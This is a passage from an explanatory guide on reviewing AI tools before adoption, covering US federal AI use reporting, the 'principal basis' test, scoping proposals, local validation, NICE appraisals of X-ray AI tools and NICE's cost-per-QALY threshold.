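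Agencies had a year to comply or stop using the system. Pilots are exempt if they are small, short and certified by the chief AI officer. Where possible, the agency should still apply the practices to a pilot and let people opt out.

The chief AI officer can also waive a practice, but must first find in writing that following it would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer has to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year, and the agency must publish a summary.

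### What agencies reported by 2026

Federal agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives the increase over 2024 as 105%, based on a 2024 total of 1,757. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives it as 69%, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,100. Some of the growth came from fuller reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, mainly because it began listing research and development projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

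Agencies classed 445 of the uses (12.3%) as high-impact. They judged that another 110 were not, although those uses fell into a category that OMB presumes to be high-impact. Brookings also matched more than 1,000 uses with their entries in the 2024 inventory, which used a broader definition. It found that 32 had lost their high-risk label, including nine that the Department of Justice uses for law enforcement, and that eight had gained one. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

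More than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Agencies may have safeguards they failed to record, so the figure is better evidence of incomplete records than of unsafe systems. Nearly 60% of all uses with a known status were pilots or not yet deployed, which makes the exemption for pilots important.

The compliance deadline came on 3 April 2026. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes how 28 agencies responded. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required fields for 90 high-impact uses and retired another four or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Energy removed the high-impact label from two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at one laboratory, so the minimum practices no longer applied to them. Five departments, including Justice and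 Homeland Security, had published no update.

Waivers were rare. FedScoop describes only one, which excused a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. Oddly, the Department of Energy had not classed the tool as high-impact. An agency has little reason to ask for a waiver, which requires paperwork and annual renewal, if it can instead decide that the use isn't high-impact.

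The USDA Office of Inspector General (2026) concluded that the Department of Agriculture had put introducing AI ahead of cybersecurity and governance. ExecutiveGov reports that the audit found 73 of the department's 82 AI uses lacked the security authorisation that federal systems need before they operate.

### The "principal basis" test

Most of the argument over the federal scheme concerns the words "principal basis". In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, issued the memo *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. It concludes that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact, although OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes pre-employment screening. OPM reasons that when an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work, the official supplies the justification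 for the decision.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to this conclusion. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports Anex-Ries's argument that summaries and recommendations about a candidate will probably strongly influence who gets the job, yet the tool would be exempt from the minimum practices. OPM's memo states that a high-impact label does not prohibit a use.

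OPM's reasoning holds if officials review each case independently. But agencies have to classify a tool before they know how officials will use it. An official with 300 applications and a ranked list may look closely at only the top 20, in which case the AI has effectively rejected the other 280.

Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who contributed to the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be easier to determine whether the AI is part of the decision process at all. That test would cover more uses, including some trivial ones. A review board could narrow them down by asking what would happen to the person affected if the output were wrong and nobody noticed. If the result would be a clumsy sentence in an internal memo, a staff member can register the tool without sending it to the full board. If someone could lose a job offer or wait too long for treatment,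 the proposal should go to the full board, whatever the tool costs. Large purchases can still go to the board on price alone.

Whoever proposes a tool shouldn't make the final decision on its category. The SBA's managers and its inspector general reached opposite conclusions about the same pilot. A board could have one of its members check a sample of the proposals that staff have classed as low risk.

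### Writing the scope

Once a proposal has passed the filter, someone has to write down the question the board will decide. HTA bodies call this the scope, and it lists the population, the use of the technology, the comparator and the outcomes that matter. An organisation's own board should add the decision-maker and, as McGill's experience suggests, the person who will carry the decision out.

*AI-GRACE*, a framework that Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026) proposed for AI agents, has similar requirements. The team names the intended outcome, measurable conditions for success, the people affected and an accountable owner. It also sets limits on what the system may do and identifies a credible alternative, such as ordinary automation or a service run by people. Nobody has yet tested whether the framework improves decisions. Setting limits still makes sense, because the same language model can power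 an assistant that only reads records or an agent that changes them.

The board should agree on the scope before anyone reads the evidence. Suppose a supplier's study shows that a system saves staff time but makes no fewer mistakes than the staff do. A board that sees this result before setting the scope may persuade itself that the purpose was always to save time. If the board had already written "fewer mistakes" in the scope, it would have to admit that the system failed on that outcome. The board can still change the scope when it learns something new, as long as it records the change and the reason.

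A scope can also be too narrow. The task force reviewing the gallstone machine, for example, could not consider alternatives. A board should normally compare an AI proposal with current practice and the best simple alternative, which may be a spreadsheet rule or an extra member of staff.

### The Danish mini-HTA

Danish hospitals have used the mini-HTA to put such questions to the person who proposes a technology. The form has four groups of questions:

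| Part of the form | A question it could prompt about an AI tool |
|---|---|
| Technology | What does the tool do, and what evidence shows that it works? |
| Patients | Whom does it affect, and how? |
| Organisation | Who will use it, and what will they stop doing? |
| Finances | What will it cost in the first year and afterwards? |

Danish decision makers liked that the form eased the introduction of new technologies. It also takes few enough resources to use for proposals that would never justify a full assessment.

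The weakness of a mini-HTA is quality control, since the answers usually depend on a single professional. Someone enthusiastic about the technology can easily choose a poor comparator or overlook an unfavourable study, and the managers who read the answers may have no way of knowing. Singapore General Hospital reduces this risk by having a specialist team prepare its mini-HTAs. A smaller organisation could ask a colleague from another department to check the comparator and look for missing evidence, which might take an afternoon.

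### A scope for sorting insurance claims

Consider an invented home insurer whose claims department wants an AI system to sort new claims. Its scope could fit on one page:

| Item | Scope |
|---|---|
| Decision | Should the insurer use the system to sort new home insurance claims into a fast queue and a standard queue? |
| Population | Customers who file a home insurance claim online. Claims that involve an injury are excluded. |
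| Use | The system reads the claim form and photographs and picks a queue. A claims handler decides whether to pay and how much, and can move the claim to the other queue. |
| Limits | The system may not refuse a claim, set a payment, accuse a customer of fraud or write to a customer. |
| Comparator | Team leaders sort the claims by hand, as they do now. The board will also consider a simple rule that sends small claims to the fast queue. |
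| Outcomes for customers | Time from claim to payment, urgent claims placed in the wrong queue, complaints, and differences between groups of customers, such as those who write poor English |
| Outcomes for the insurer | Staff hours, running costs and mistaken payments in the fast queue |
| Decision-maker | The head of claims, who must reply to the board's recommendation in writing |
| Owner | The claims operations manager, who makes sure that handlers have time to correct the sorting |

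The scope already helps to classify the proposal, even without figures for costs or benefits, which belong in the evidence and the later weighing of it. The proposal should go to the full board, although the department might call the system low risk because a handler makes every payment decision. The system alone picks the queue at first, and a family with a burst pipe could wait much longer for help if it picks the wrong one.

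Suppose the department had asked only for permission to "use AI in claims". The lawyer on the board might imagine a system that refuses claims and object to it, while the finance director might imagine one that drafts letters and see nothing to discuss. They could argue for an hour even if they would agree about each of those systems.

The vague version also leaves the board unable to judge evidence. A supplier could report that its model reads claim forms with 95% accuracy, but the board couldn't tell whether that was good enough without knowing what happens to the other 5% and how often team leaders make the same mistake. Approving the request would let the department add automatic refusals later and say that it had permission, while refusing it would block the letters too. The sensible response is to send the request back and ask for a separate scope for each use.

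### Tools already in use

A new board will find that staff already use AI, often without a defined scope or approval. Parker and colleagues report that some health systems have carried out or considered a "look-back" to register tools they introduced before they had a review process. Outside pressure can prompt this work. In September 2022, California's attorney general began asking hospital chief executives for a list of the commercial decision-making tools their hospitals used, which made clear the need for a central inventory.

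Such lists are hard to complete. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the tax authority's inventory omitted some of its uses of AI, even though it has had a legal duty to keep one. A company that sends round a single email will probably do worse. Purchasing and IT records can reveal tools that staff forget to mention. Staff may also hide a tool if they expect to lose it, so a board could promise that nobody will get into trouble for registering one before a set date.

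General-purpose chatbots need slightly different treatment because one product may have hundreds of minor uses. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) lets agencies report certain widely used commercial AI in consolidated form and other uses individually. A company could similarly register its chatbot once for everyday writing and require a separate entry when a department uses it to compare job applicants.

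The board can then sort the existing tools by their effect on people, as it does new proposals, and review first the ones that could do the most harm. It needn't switch everything off in the meantime, since stopping a tool abruptly can also hurt people if staff have forgotten the old way of working or have been reassigned. But if a tool could cause serious injury and has no evidence behind it, the board should suspend it until someone has tested it.

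For an existing tool, the board is choosing between keeping it and stopping it, so the comparator in the scope should be how staff would work without the tool from now on, including the cost of changing back. Writing down the outcomes before asking the tool's users for their opinion gives the board some protection against the preference for familiar technology that the Quebec units showed.

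## Setting the evidence a proposal must bring

A good scope lists the results that would count as success. For the home insurer's claims system, one of them is the number of urgent claims sent to the wrong queue. The supplier may instead bring a high score on a public collection of claim photographs, which may be correct but is little evidence of how the system handles burst pipes. The board has to decide which statements about the system a proposer must support, and how strong the support must be.

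### Four levels of evidence

Evidence about an AI system can support four different claims, and each needs its own kind of study.

| Claim | Study that can support it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The system is accurate on test data | Comparison of its output with the right answers on stored cases | The organisation's own cases may differ |
| The system is accurate here | The same comparison on the organisation's own recent cases | Staff may ignore the output or trust it too much |
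| People work better with it | Comparison of staff with and without the system | Delays or shortages later in the process may cancel the gain |
| Outcomes improve | Randomised trial, or a before-and-after comparison that includes a site without the system | The benefit may fade if the system, the staff or the cases change |

Medical studies usually report a test's accuracy as two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test does not flag.

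Suppose a lung cancer tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. In a specialist clinic where 20% of patients have cancer, 10,000 X-rays would produce 1,800 correct alarms and 800 false ones. Cancer is much rarer among GPs' patients. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* that only 0.6% of the chest X-rays GPs requested at five English hospital trusts were followed by a lung cancer diagnosis. At that rate, the same tool would produce 54 correct alarms and 994 false ones per 10,000 X-rays. Its sensitivity may also be lower, because clinic patients tend to have more advanced disease, which is easier to see.

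Showing that an AI tool is accurate in the right setting still doesn't show that staff will do better work with it. They may dismiss a correct alarm or accept a wrong one, but they can also correct the software's mistakes. NICE's *Artificial intelligence technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays in urgent care*, a set of public comments and replies, discusses a review by Husarek and colleagues. In that review, AI working alone reported more non-existent fractures than human readers, yet people with AI help had the same specificity as people without it. The readers presumably rejected many of the software's false alarms. A board that saw only the figures for AI working alone would have overestimated how many false alarms staff would report when using it.

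### The Epic sepsis model

A well-known example of the risk of relying on a supplier's figures is the sepsis model that Epic, a large US supplier of electronic patient records, built into its software. The model estimated each patient's risk of sepsis from data already in the record. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it despite little independent evidence of its accuracy.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) retrospectively compared the model's scores with what happened to patients in 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

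One of their measures was the area under the curve, which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

At an alert threshold of 6 points, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%). Of those, 843 involved sepsis, so staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with it. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was 33%.

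The model added even less to what doctors already did. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. Doctors had acted promptly anyway for most of the patients it flagged correctly.

The researchers studied one health system and used old records, so they measured the model's accuracy but not how its alerts affected care. Epic has since replaced the version they tested. The revised model, released in 2022, uses a more widely accepted definition of sepsis and relies less on doctors' antibiotic orders, which are a sign that somebody already suspects an infection. Epic also advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it in care. The 2021 results are therefore not evidence against the current model, but they are still a good reason to test any such model locally.

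### Local validation

Local validation means testing a system on the adopting organisation's own data and workflow before relying on it. The easiest test uses stored records. A better one runs the system on new cases for a few weeks while staff work as usual, without seeing its output. Someone then compares the output with the right answers and counts the mistakes.

The test should measure alarms per shift as well as accuracy. A ward's nurses might be able to answer only five alarms a night when the system raises 20, and the board could not learn that from a published study. The board should also agree on a pass mark before the test, for the same reason it agrees on the scope before reading the evidence.

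An ordinary sample may contain too few rare cases to measure how often a system gets them wrong. Suppose the home insurer tests its claims system on 2,000 old claims, of which 40 were urgent, and the system puts four of the 40 in the standard queue. The error rate for urgent claims is 10%, but with so few of them the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 24%. The insurer would do better to collect several hundred urgent claims from past years and test the system on those. It would still need the ordinary sample to estimate how many claims the system wrongly marks as urgent.

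Some systems do tasks that have no single right answer. To test a system that drafts patient letters, a hospital could mix the system's drafts with letters that doctors wrote and ask other doctors to mark the errors without knowing which is which. This also measures how many errors doctors make, which people often underestimate.

A local test should look at need as well as accuracy, as one UK hospital's experience shows. The hospital tried an AI fracture tool for just over a year, according to an account the Society and College of Radiographers passed on in its comments to NICE. An internal audit found about 15% false positives, especially on images of hips and of children, and about 5% false negatives. The reviewers judged the tool safe and effective for triage, but the emergency department declined to keep it because staff there believed it would add little protection. The account is anecdotal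 and doesn't give the number of X-rays, but the department's view is plausible because the hospital had no backlog and reported every X-ray the following day. A hospital with a backlog could reasonably have kept the same tool.

### Faster reports without faster diagnosis

The LungIMPACT trial, by Woznitza and colleagues, tested whether better work by staff led to better results for patients. It used qXR, a Qure.ai tool that looks for abnormalities on chest X-rays. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, a related study of staff and patient views, notes that the tool had shown high sensitivity and specificity in earlier tests.

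The researchers randomised days rather than patients. On some days the software moved suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue for immediate reporting, and on others it didn't. Staff could see the AI's findings every day, so the trial tested only the change in priority. The analysis covered 93,326 X-rays from July 2023 to December 2024.

| Median time from X-ray | With AI priority | Without AI priority |
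|---|---|---|
| To the X-ray report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |

The two-day difference in time to diagnosis could easily have been due to chance, and the researchers found no significant difference in cancer stage or time to treatment. Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, explained why in Clinical Services Journal's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*: "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next." Patients still had to wait for a scan, a clinic appointment and a meeting of specialists.

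An earlier study by members of the same team supports this explanation. In that study, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious results for a CT scan the same day. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32, although the study included few cancers. During LungIMPACT, only 172 patients had a CT scan on the day of their X-ray.

The extra findings also created work. The AI and the radiology report disagreed about something on 30% of the X-rays. When experts reviewed 26,505 of these disagreements, they found nothing to act on in about four-fifths. But in 53 patients who turned out to have lung cancer, the AI had marked the X-ray as abnormal and the report had not. These patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both had found something abnormal. The researchers made this comparison after the trial, and the AI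 may have reacted to something other than the cancer, so the result justifies more study but doesn't prove that the radiologists were wrong.

Simple before-and-after comparisons can easily make an AI tool look more effective than it is. Woznitza and colleagues describe a Scottish hospital where the average time to cancer treatment fell from 58 days to 51 after it introduced an AI tool. The hospital had also added a radiologist, administrative support and someone to guide patients through the process, so nobody could tell how much of the seven-day reduction came from the AI.

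Measuring outcomes can require a very large sample. Because lung cancer is so rare among GPs' patients, the LungIMPACT team planned for 100,000 X-rays to detect a ten-day improvement. An ordinary organisation can use the same design to measure a more common outcome. The insurer could switch its claims system on for randomly chosen days and compare how long customers wait for payment. The test would need only a few months and a schedule of on and off days, as long as staff handled claims the same way on both.

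### NICE's proportionality rule

Few proposals deserve a trial of that size. NICE's manual for technology appraisals gives a general rule for how much evidence to demand. The more a technology would affect NHS resources, the more certain a committee will want to be of its value. The committee must also consider how likely its decision is to be wrong, how a wrong decision would affect patients and the NHS, and whether anyone could reduce the harm.

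An AI proposal needs stronger evidence when it would use more resources or when its mistakes could do more harm. A hospital that puts an expensive system on every ward needs strong evidence even if each mistake is small, because it could have spent the money and training time on something else. A free tool that ranks patients' messages also needs strong evidence, because a mistake could delay urgent treatment. A small pilot that staff can stop quickly needs less evidence.

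NICE allows its committees to accept more uncertainty in three situations where good evidence is particularly hard to produce: rare diseases, treatments mainly for children, and innovative and complex technologies.

A reader might object that these exceptions let weak evidence through. A useless treatment can harm a child or a person with a rare disease as much as anyone else. "Innovative and complex" could also describe nearly every AI product, so a supplier might present its failure to run a study as a sign that its product is advanced.

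NICE reasons that the standard of proof should reflect what researchers could have achieved. If only 80 people in a country have a disease, a committee that insisted on a large trial would in effect refuse every treatment for it. The manual requires a committee to consider how the condition or the technology makes evidence hard to collect before it makes an exception. The committee should be cautious if the company hasn't provided the best evidence anyone could reasonably expect, and it must weigh the risks to patients in every case.

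The safeguard depends on committees being willing to tell suppliers that they could have provided better evidence. That should be easy for most AI systems. A hospital has thousands of old X-rays and an insurer has thousands of old claims, so a supplier can test its product on them fairly cheaply. A supplier has a better excuse for missing evidence if its system predicts a very rare event, but the difficulty of testing doesn't make the system any safer.

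### Fracture detection in urgent care

NICE has judged AI tools through early value assessment, a separate process for promising technologies whose evidence is still incomplete. A committee decides whether the NHS can use a tool while its makers collect more evidence, or whether it should be used only in research.

In January 2025, NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* allowed four tools to be used in urgent care for two years while the companies gather evidence. Nurses and emergency doctors in urgent care often read X-rays before a specialist can, and they miss some fractures. The committee had 16 studies, and its key examples compared the share of fractures readers found with and without the software.

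| Tool | Readers | Sensitivity without AI | Sensitivity with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoneView | Emergency physicians | 61% | 74% |
| RBfracture | Emergency care staff | 74% | 83% |
| Rayvolve | Emergency care staff | 79% | 94% |
| TechCare Alert | Radiologists | 92% | 95% |

None of the key studies found that AI help reduced specificity. The radiologists improved least, probably because they had missed so few fractures to begin with.

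The committee knew this evidence was weak. Most of the studies used old X-rays, which readers saw without the patient or the case notes, and none took place in UK urgent care. Clinical experts said the unaided readers had done worse than real staff would, which makes the software look more helpful than it is. In some studies, the AI's own result had helped determine which answer counted as correct.

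Software versions caused another problem. In one study, readers using Rayvolve had a specificity of 67% to 75%, compared with 87% for unaided readers in another study. The company replied that the researchers had tested an outdated version. The committee turned to a different study with better results and gave the tool the benefit of the doubt. A board can avoid this dispute by asking suppliers to state which software version produced each result.

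The committee approved the four tools largely because it judged the clinical risk low. A professional still makes the treatment decision, and a radiologist or specially trained radiographer later writes the definitive report, so a second person may catch a fracture that the AI and the first reader both missed. The committee also thought the tools could plausibly be worth their cost, although the estimates were too uncertain to rule out a net loss.

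The committee considered several possible harms. Staff might rely on the software and lose some skill, or concentrate on fractures and overlook a tumour. False alarms could send people for unnecessary scans and appointments. The software might also work less well for groups underrepresented in its training data. The committee suggested that staff read each X-ray themselves before looking at the AI's answer, and asked hospitals to write a procedure for disagreements.

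Some commenters on the draft were unconvinced. One wrote that the evidence included too little unbiased, forward-looking research to justify using AI in the NHS. A radiographer cited an audit of 37,000 specialist reports that found a sensitivity of 98%, far above the figures for readers in the studies. The audit is a poor comparison because it measured trained reporters, and the tools are for less specialised staff. NICE accepted that the evidence had limits but replied that the risk of using the tools while collecting more evidence was low.

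The Royal Osteoporosis Society asked what the software adds if staff must first read the X-ray without it. NICE answered that reading the X-ray unaided preserves staff skills and that AI could still improve the diagnosis. Both points are reasonable, but with this precaution the tool is unlikely to save much time.

The assessors found no study that compared readers with and without the fifth tool, qMSK, so the committee limited it to research. The other four tools' results couldn't be used as evidence for qMSK, because the products use different algorithms and training data.

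NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures* (2025) suggests two studies for the four approved tools. In one, urgent care staff read the same cases with and without AI, and their readings are ideally compared with those of an expert panel that has seen the clinical notes. The researchers should also test the software alone to separate its mistakes from those of its users. The other study follows patients before and after a centre adopts the tool, counting unnecessary referrals and patients called back to hospital. It includes a centre that has not adopted the tool, to help account for other changes. Companies may not deliver this kind of evidence after approval.

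### Chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer

The same NICE committee had reached a stricter verdict in September 2023. In *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays*, it concluded that all 14 tools it considered for GP-requested X-rays needed more research. Hospitals already using one could continue only under an evaluation framework and with a clinician reviewing each image.

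The assessors found no relevant evidence for 10 of the 14 tools. Six studies compared specialists with and without AI, but it was unclear who had referred the patients. Another five compared AI alone with specialists alone, although the NHS doesn't use the software that way. Only one of these 11 studies clearly involved GPs' patients, and all 11 looked back at old cases. Some excluded poor images or very small nodules, which are among the cases where help would be most useful.

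The results were mixed. One study of a tool called Red dot found significantly higher sensitivity for lung cancer with AI, but the studies of lung nodules found no significant differences in accuracy. In one comparison, 97% of the X-rays that AI alone classified as normal were normal, against 94% for clinicians alone. The committee thought identifying normal X-rays was the most promising use of AI, but worried that clinicians might look less carefully at an X-ray the AI had already classified as normal. Neither of the two studies that measured reading time found that AI reduced it, although the NHS mainly needed faster reports.

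The committee feared that patients could lose the chance of early treatment if the software missed a cancer. It also feared that too many false alarms would put healthy people through worrying and unnecessary CT scans and make other patients wait longer for a scan. Without evidence about GPs' patients, the committee couldn't tell whether the benefits would outweigh these risks.

### Why the verdicts differed

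Neither set of studies was good, since both relied mainly on old cases from settings unlike the one where the NHS would use the software. The fracture studies did show a fairly consistent improvement when emergency staff used the tools, but the chest X-ray studies showed no consistent improvement for any group of users.

The stage of care at which the software is used probably mattered as much. An urgent care nurse's reading of an X-ray is provisional, and a specialist reports on it later. The chest X-ray software helps the specialist who writes the final report, so if it misleads them, there may be no further check until the patient gets worse. A missed cancer is also usually more dangerous than a missed wrist fracture.

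The fracture committee's reliance on a later check is open to question, because the specialist's report can take days or even weeks, and a patient could walk on a broken ankle in the meantime. A hospital that adopts one of the tools should find out how long its own reports take before it accepts that the risk is low. Any organisation whose proposal promises that a person will review the output should likewise find out how long that review takes.

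### Changes in 2026

NICE had not changed the fracture recommendations by May 2026, and the two-year evidence period runs until January 2027. NICE was also still calling for more research in its chest X-ray recommendations in July 2026. The only change to the list since 2023 was the removal of Red dot, which is no longer sold in the UK.

The government has moved faster, announcing £20 million in June 2026 to put AI chest X-ray tools in every NHS trust in England by 2029 (Department of Health and Social Care, *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, 2026). Half of the trusts already had them. In the press release, the department calls the technology "proven" and reports that radiologists now analyse scans in an average of four days, compared with eight days previously for the most complex cases. The two figures may not describe the same kinds of scan, and the department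 mentions no comparison group.

LungIMPACT tested whether AI should reorder the queue, but the government also wants the tools to give radiologists a second check, so the trial doesn't settle whether the programme is a mistake. Still, the government's headline evidence is about faster reports, and the trial found that faster reports didn't bring earlier diagnoses. According to NICE, evaluations in the hospitals using the tools aim to fill the gaps in the evidence. Until they do, it would be fairer to call the tools promising than proven.

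NICE may return to the question. HTN's *NICE launches national health tech access programme to support tech roll out* (2026) reported that in February 2026 NICE announced a programme extending technology appraisals, with their guaranteed funding, to some devices and software. Ministers have referred AI for chest X-rays to the programme, but NICE describes the referral as "subject to further evidence". The committees have supported AI for other uses. In December, draft guidance recommended five tools for detecting prostate cancer, according to Healthcare Today's *NICE recommends AI tools to help spot prostate cancer* (2026).

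### Minimum evidence by level of risk

The table below combines NICE's proportionality rule, its two AI assessments, LungIMPACT and the Epic case. No official body has issued it as a standard. It is stricter than NICE was about the fracture tools, because it requires local validation before use. A single organisation can do that with fairly little work, while a national committee would have to arrange it in dozens of hospitals.

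The risk level depends on what would happen if a mistake went unnoticed, which is the same question used to sort proposals. A board should ask for the evidence in the next row down if the system will be expensive or hard to remove. It can accept less evidence for a short pilot in which staff check every output against their usual method.

| Risk level | Example | Minimum evidence before use |
|---|---|---|
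| Low: a mistake causes minor inconvenience | Drafting internal memos | The supplier's test results and a short trial by the staff who will use it |
| Moderate: a mistake costs someone time or money, but staff can put it right | Sorting insurance claims into queues | Local validation, with enough urgent or unusual cases to estimate the error rate |
| High, with a prompt check: a mistake could cause serious harm, but a second person reviews every case in time to prevent it | Helping urgent care staff to find fractures | Studies of similar staff with and without the system, local validation, and proof that the second review happens in time |
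| High, without a later check: a mistake could cause serious harm before anyone finds it | Helping specialists to write final reports on chest X-rays | A forward-looking study of staff with and without the system in the same kind of setting, silent local validation on new cases, and evidence of better outcomes, from a randomised trial if feasible |

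## Weighing benefits and costs when the evidence is uncertain

A proposal can include all the evidence a board asks for and still be a poor use of money. The home insurer's claims system might sort claims accurately but cost more to run than it saves, and even after a good local test, the board may not know whether it will save anything. The board has to weigh the likely benefit against the cost, then consider how much it would lose if it is wrong.

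### NICE's threshold and net health benefit

NICE normally considers a treatment good value if each extra quality-adjusted life year (QALY) costs the NHS no more than £25,000 to £35,000. Until April 2026 the range was £20,000 to £30,000. NICE has pointed out that people often mistake this threshold for a limit on what the NHS may spend on one patient in a year. A medicine can cost far more than that and still be good value, because NICE looks only at its extra cost over current care and the extra health it provides.

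The threshold stands for opportunity cost. A medicine that costs more than current care takes money from other NHS services, and the patients who would have used those services lose some health. Net health benefit subtracts their loss from the gain:

Net health benefit = QALYs gained − extra cost ÷ threshold

Suppose a treatment adds 0.5 QALYs per patient and costs an extra £14,000, so its ICER is £28,000 per QALY. Its net health benefit depends on how much health the NHS could have bought with the £14,000.

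| Threshold per QALY | QALYs that £14,000 would buy elsewhere | Net health benefit |
|---|---|---|
| £15,000 | 0.93 | −0.43 |
| £20,000 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| £25,000 | 0.56 | −0.06 |
| £30,000 | 0.47 | +0.03 |
| £35,000 | 0.40 | +0.10 |

A positive figure means the population as a whole gains health. The treatment does more good than harm at £35,000, but slightly more harm than good at £25,000, where other patients lose more health than the treated patients gain.

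NICE's manual sets no single limit on the extra cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) gained above which a committee must reject a technology. Below £25,000 per QALY, the committee normally accepts the technology if it trusts the estimate. Between £25,000 and £35,000, it must explicitly consider how certain the estimate is, whether the QALYs miss some benefit, and the effect on health inequalities. Above £35,000, the case for the technology must get stronger as the cost per QALY rises.

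The same range applies to technologies that save money but provide slightly worse care, as some AI systems may. If a system saves £1,000 per patient but reduces each patient's health by 0.02 QALY, about a week of full health, the net health benefit at £25,000 per QALY is 0.04 − 0.02 = +0.02 QALY per patient. This assumes that the hospital spends the £1,000 on care for somebody else. If the money goes towards a deficit instead, the patients get worse care with no health gain elsewhere to offset it.

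### Who raised the threshold

The government decided on the increase and announced it on 1 December 2025 as part of a trade deal with the United States. Britain agreed to spend more on medicines and received tariff-free access to the US market for its pharmaceutical exports for at least three years. NICE (2025) said the purpose was to improve the operating environment for drug companies in the UK.

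Ministers needed a new power to set NICE's standard threshold because, as the UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations* explained, they could not previously direct NICE on its procedures. On 3 March 2026, the government laid regulations before Parliament that gave them a limited power to do so. No government had changed the standard range since NICE's creation, and NICE had earlier said on its website that a pricing agreement with the industry fixed the range until the end of 2028.

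The increase applies to technology appraisals, including those already under way. NICE does not plan to reopen past refusals, and it knew of no plan to change the much higher threshold for treatments of ultra-rare diseases.

NICE will recommend few additional medicines under its higher threshold range. It already recommended 91% of the medicines it evaluated, around 70 a year, and expected the change to add three to five medicines or new uses a year. Marshall (2026), in *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*, reports that the drug companies' association, the ABPI, estimated that 15,000 patients a year could benefit.

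Economists disagreed about the process as well as the figure. In OHE's *NICE’s new cost-effectiveness threshold*, health economists wrote that elected ministers should arguably set the threshold because it reflects social priorities, and asked whether any evidence supported the choice of £25,000 to £35,000. Francis Ruiz, a policy adviser at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, objected in the school's *Should the NHS pay more for treatments* (2025) that using the threshold for wider economic policy "muddies NICE's role as the arbiter of value".

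An organisation's executives can reasonably tell its review board how much value a project must offer, just as ministers can tell NICE, but they should do so before they know which proposals will benefit. If the chief executive lowers the requirement when a favoured supplier applies, the board can no longer compare that proposal fairly with the ones it has refused.

### The objection about displaced care

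Many health economists thought the old range was already too high. *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment* cites an estimate, from 2008/09 data, that existing NHS services produced one QALY for every £12,936 spent. The health department uses £15,000 per QALY in its impact assessments. If that figure is right, a medicine costing £30,000 per QALY takes two QALYs from other patients for each one it provides.

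A study in *The Lancet* applied this reasoning to decisions about new drugs in England from 2000 to 2020. According to LSE's *More health lost than gained from NHS spending on new medicines* (2024), the drugs gave patients 3.75 million additional years of full health and cost £75 billion. The same money could have bought about 5 million years from existing services. The conclusion depends on the implied cost of existing services, which is £15,000 per QALY (one year of full health).

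The argument intensified in July 2026, when Cross, Claxton and Hill, in *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals*, estimated that the deal would cause about 229,000 excess deaths by 2036. They put the extra cost to the NHS in England at £44.7 billion and used past data on how NHS spending affects mortality to estimate the deaths. The threshold increase accounts for only part of the estimated deaths, because the deal also reduced the rebates that drug companies pay and committed the government to roughly double spending on new medicines as a share of the economy.

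Critics replied in *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?* that the estimate counts the health lost elsewhere but not the health that the medicines provide. It also assumes that managers would cut care of average value, when they might cut the least useful services first, and it ignores the steep fall in a medicine's price when its patent expires. To test the method, the critics applied it to recent pay rises for resident doctors in England and got 110,000 to 130,000 deaths.

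The critics are right that 229,000 is not a forecast of the deal's net effect, because a net effect has to include the benefits. Their comparison with doctors' pay is weaker, because patients do lose something if the NHS funds a pay rise by cutting care, and a large answer doesn't make the question absurd. Both groups want the government to publish its own impact assessment. In September 2026, the chairs of six parliamentary committees asked the National Audit Office to investigate the deal, according to pharmaphorum's *MPs seek probe into UK-US pharma deal's impact on NHS*.

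NICE has to work with an average because it doesn't know which services hospitals will cut to pay for a medicine. A company's review board has an advantage because it can ask the finance director which project will lose its budget or its data scientists if the claims system goes ahead, and then compare that project with the claims system.

### How committees have applied the new range

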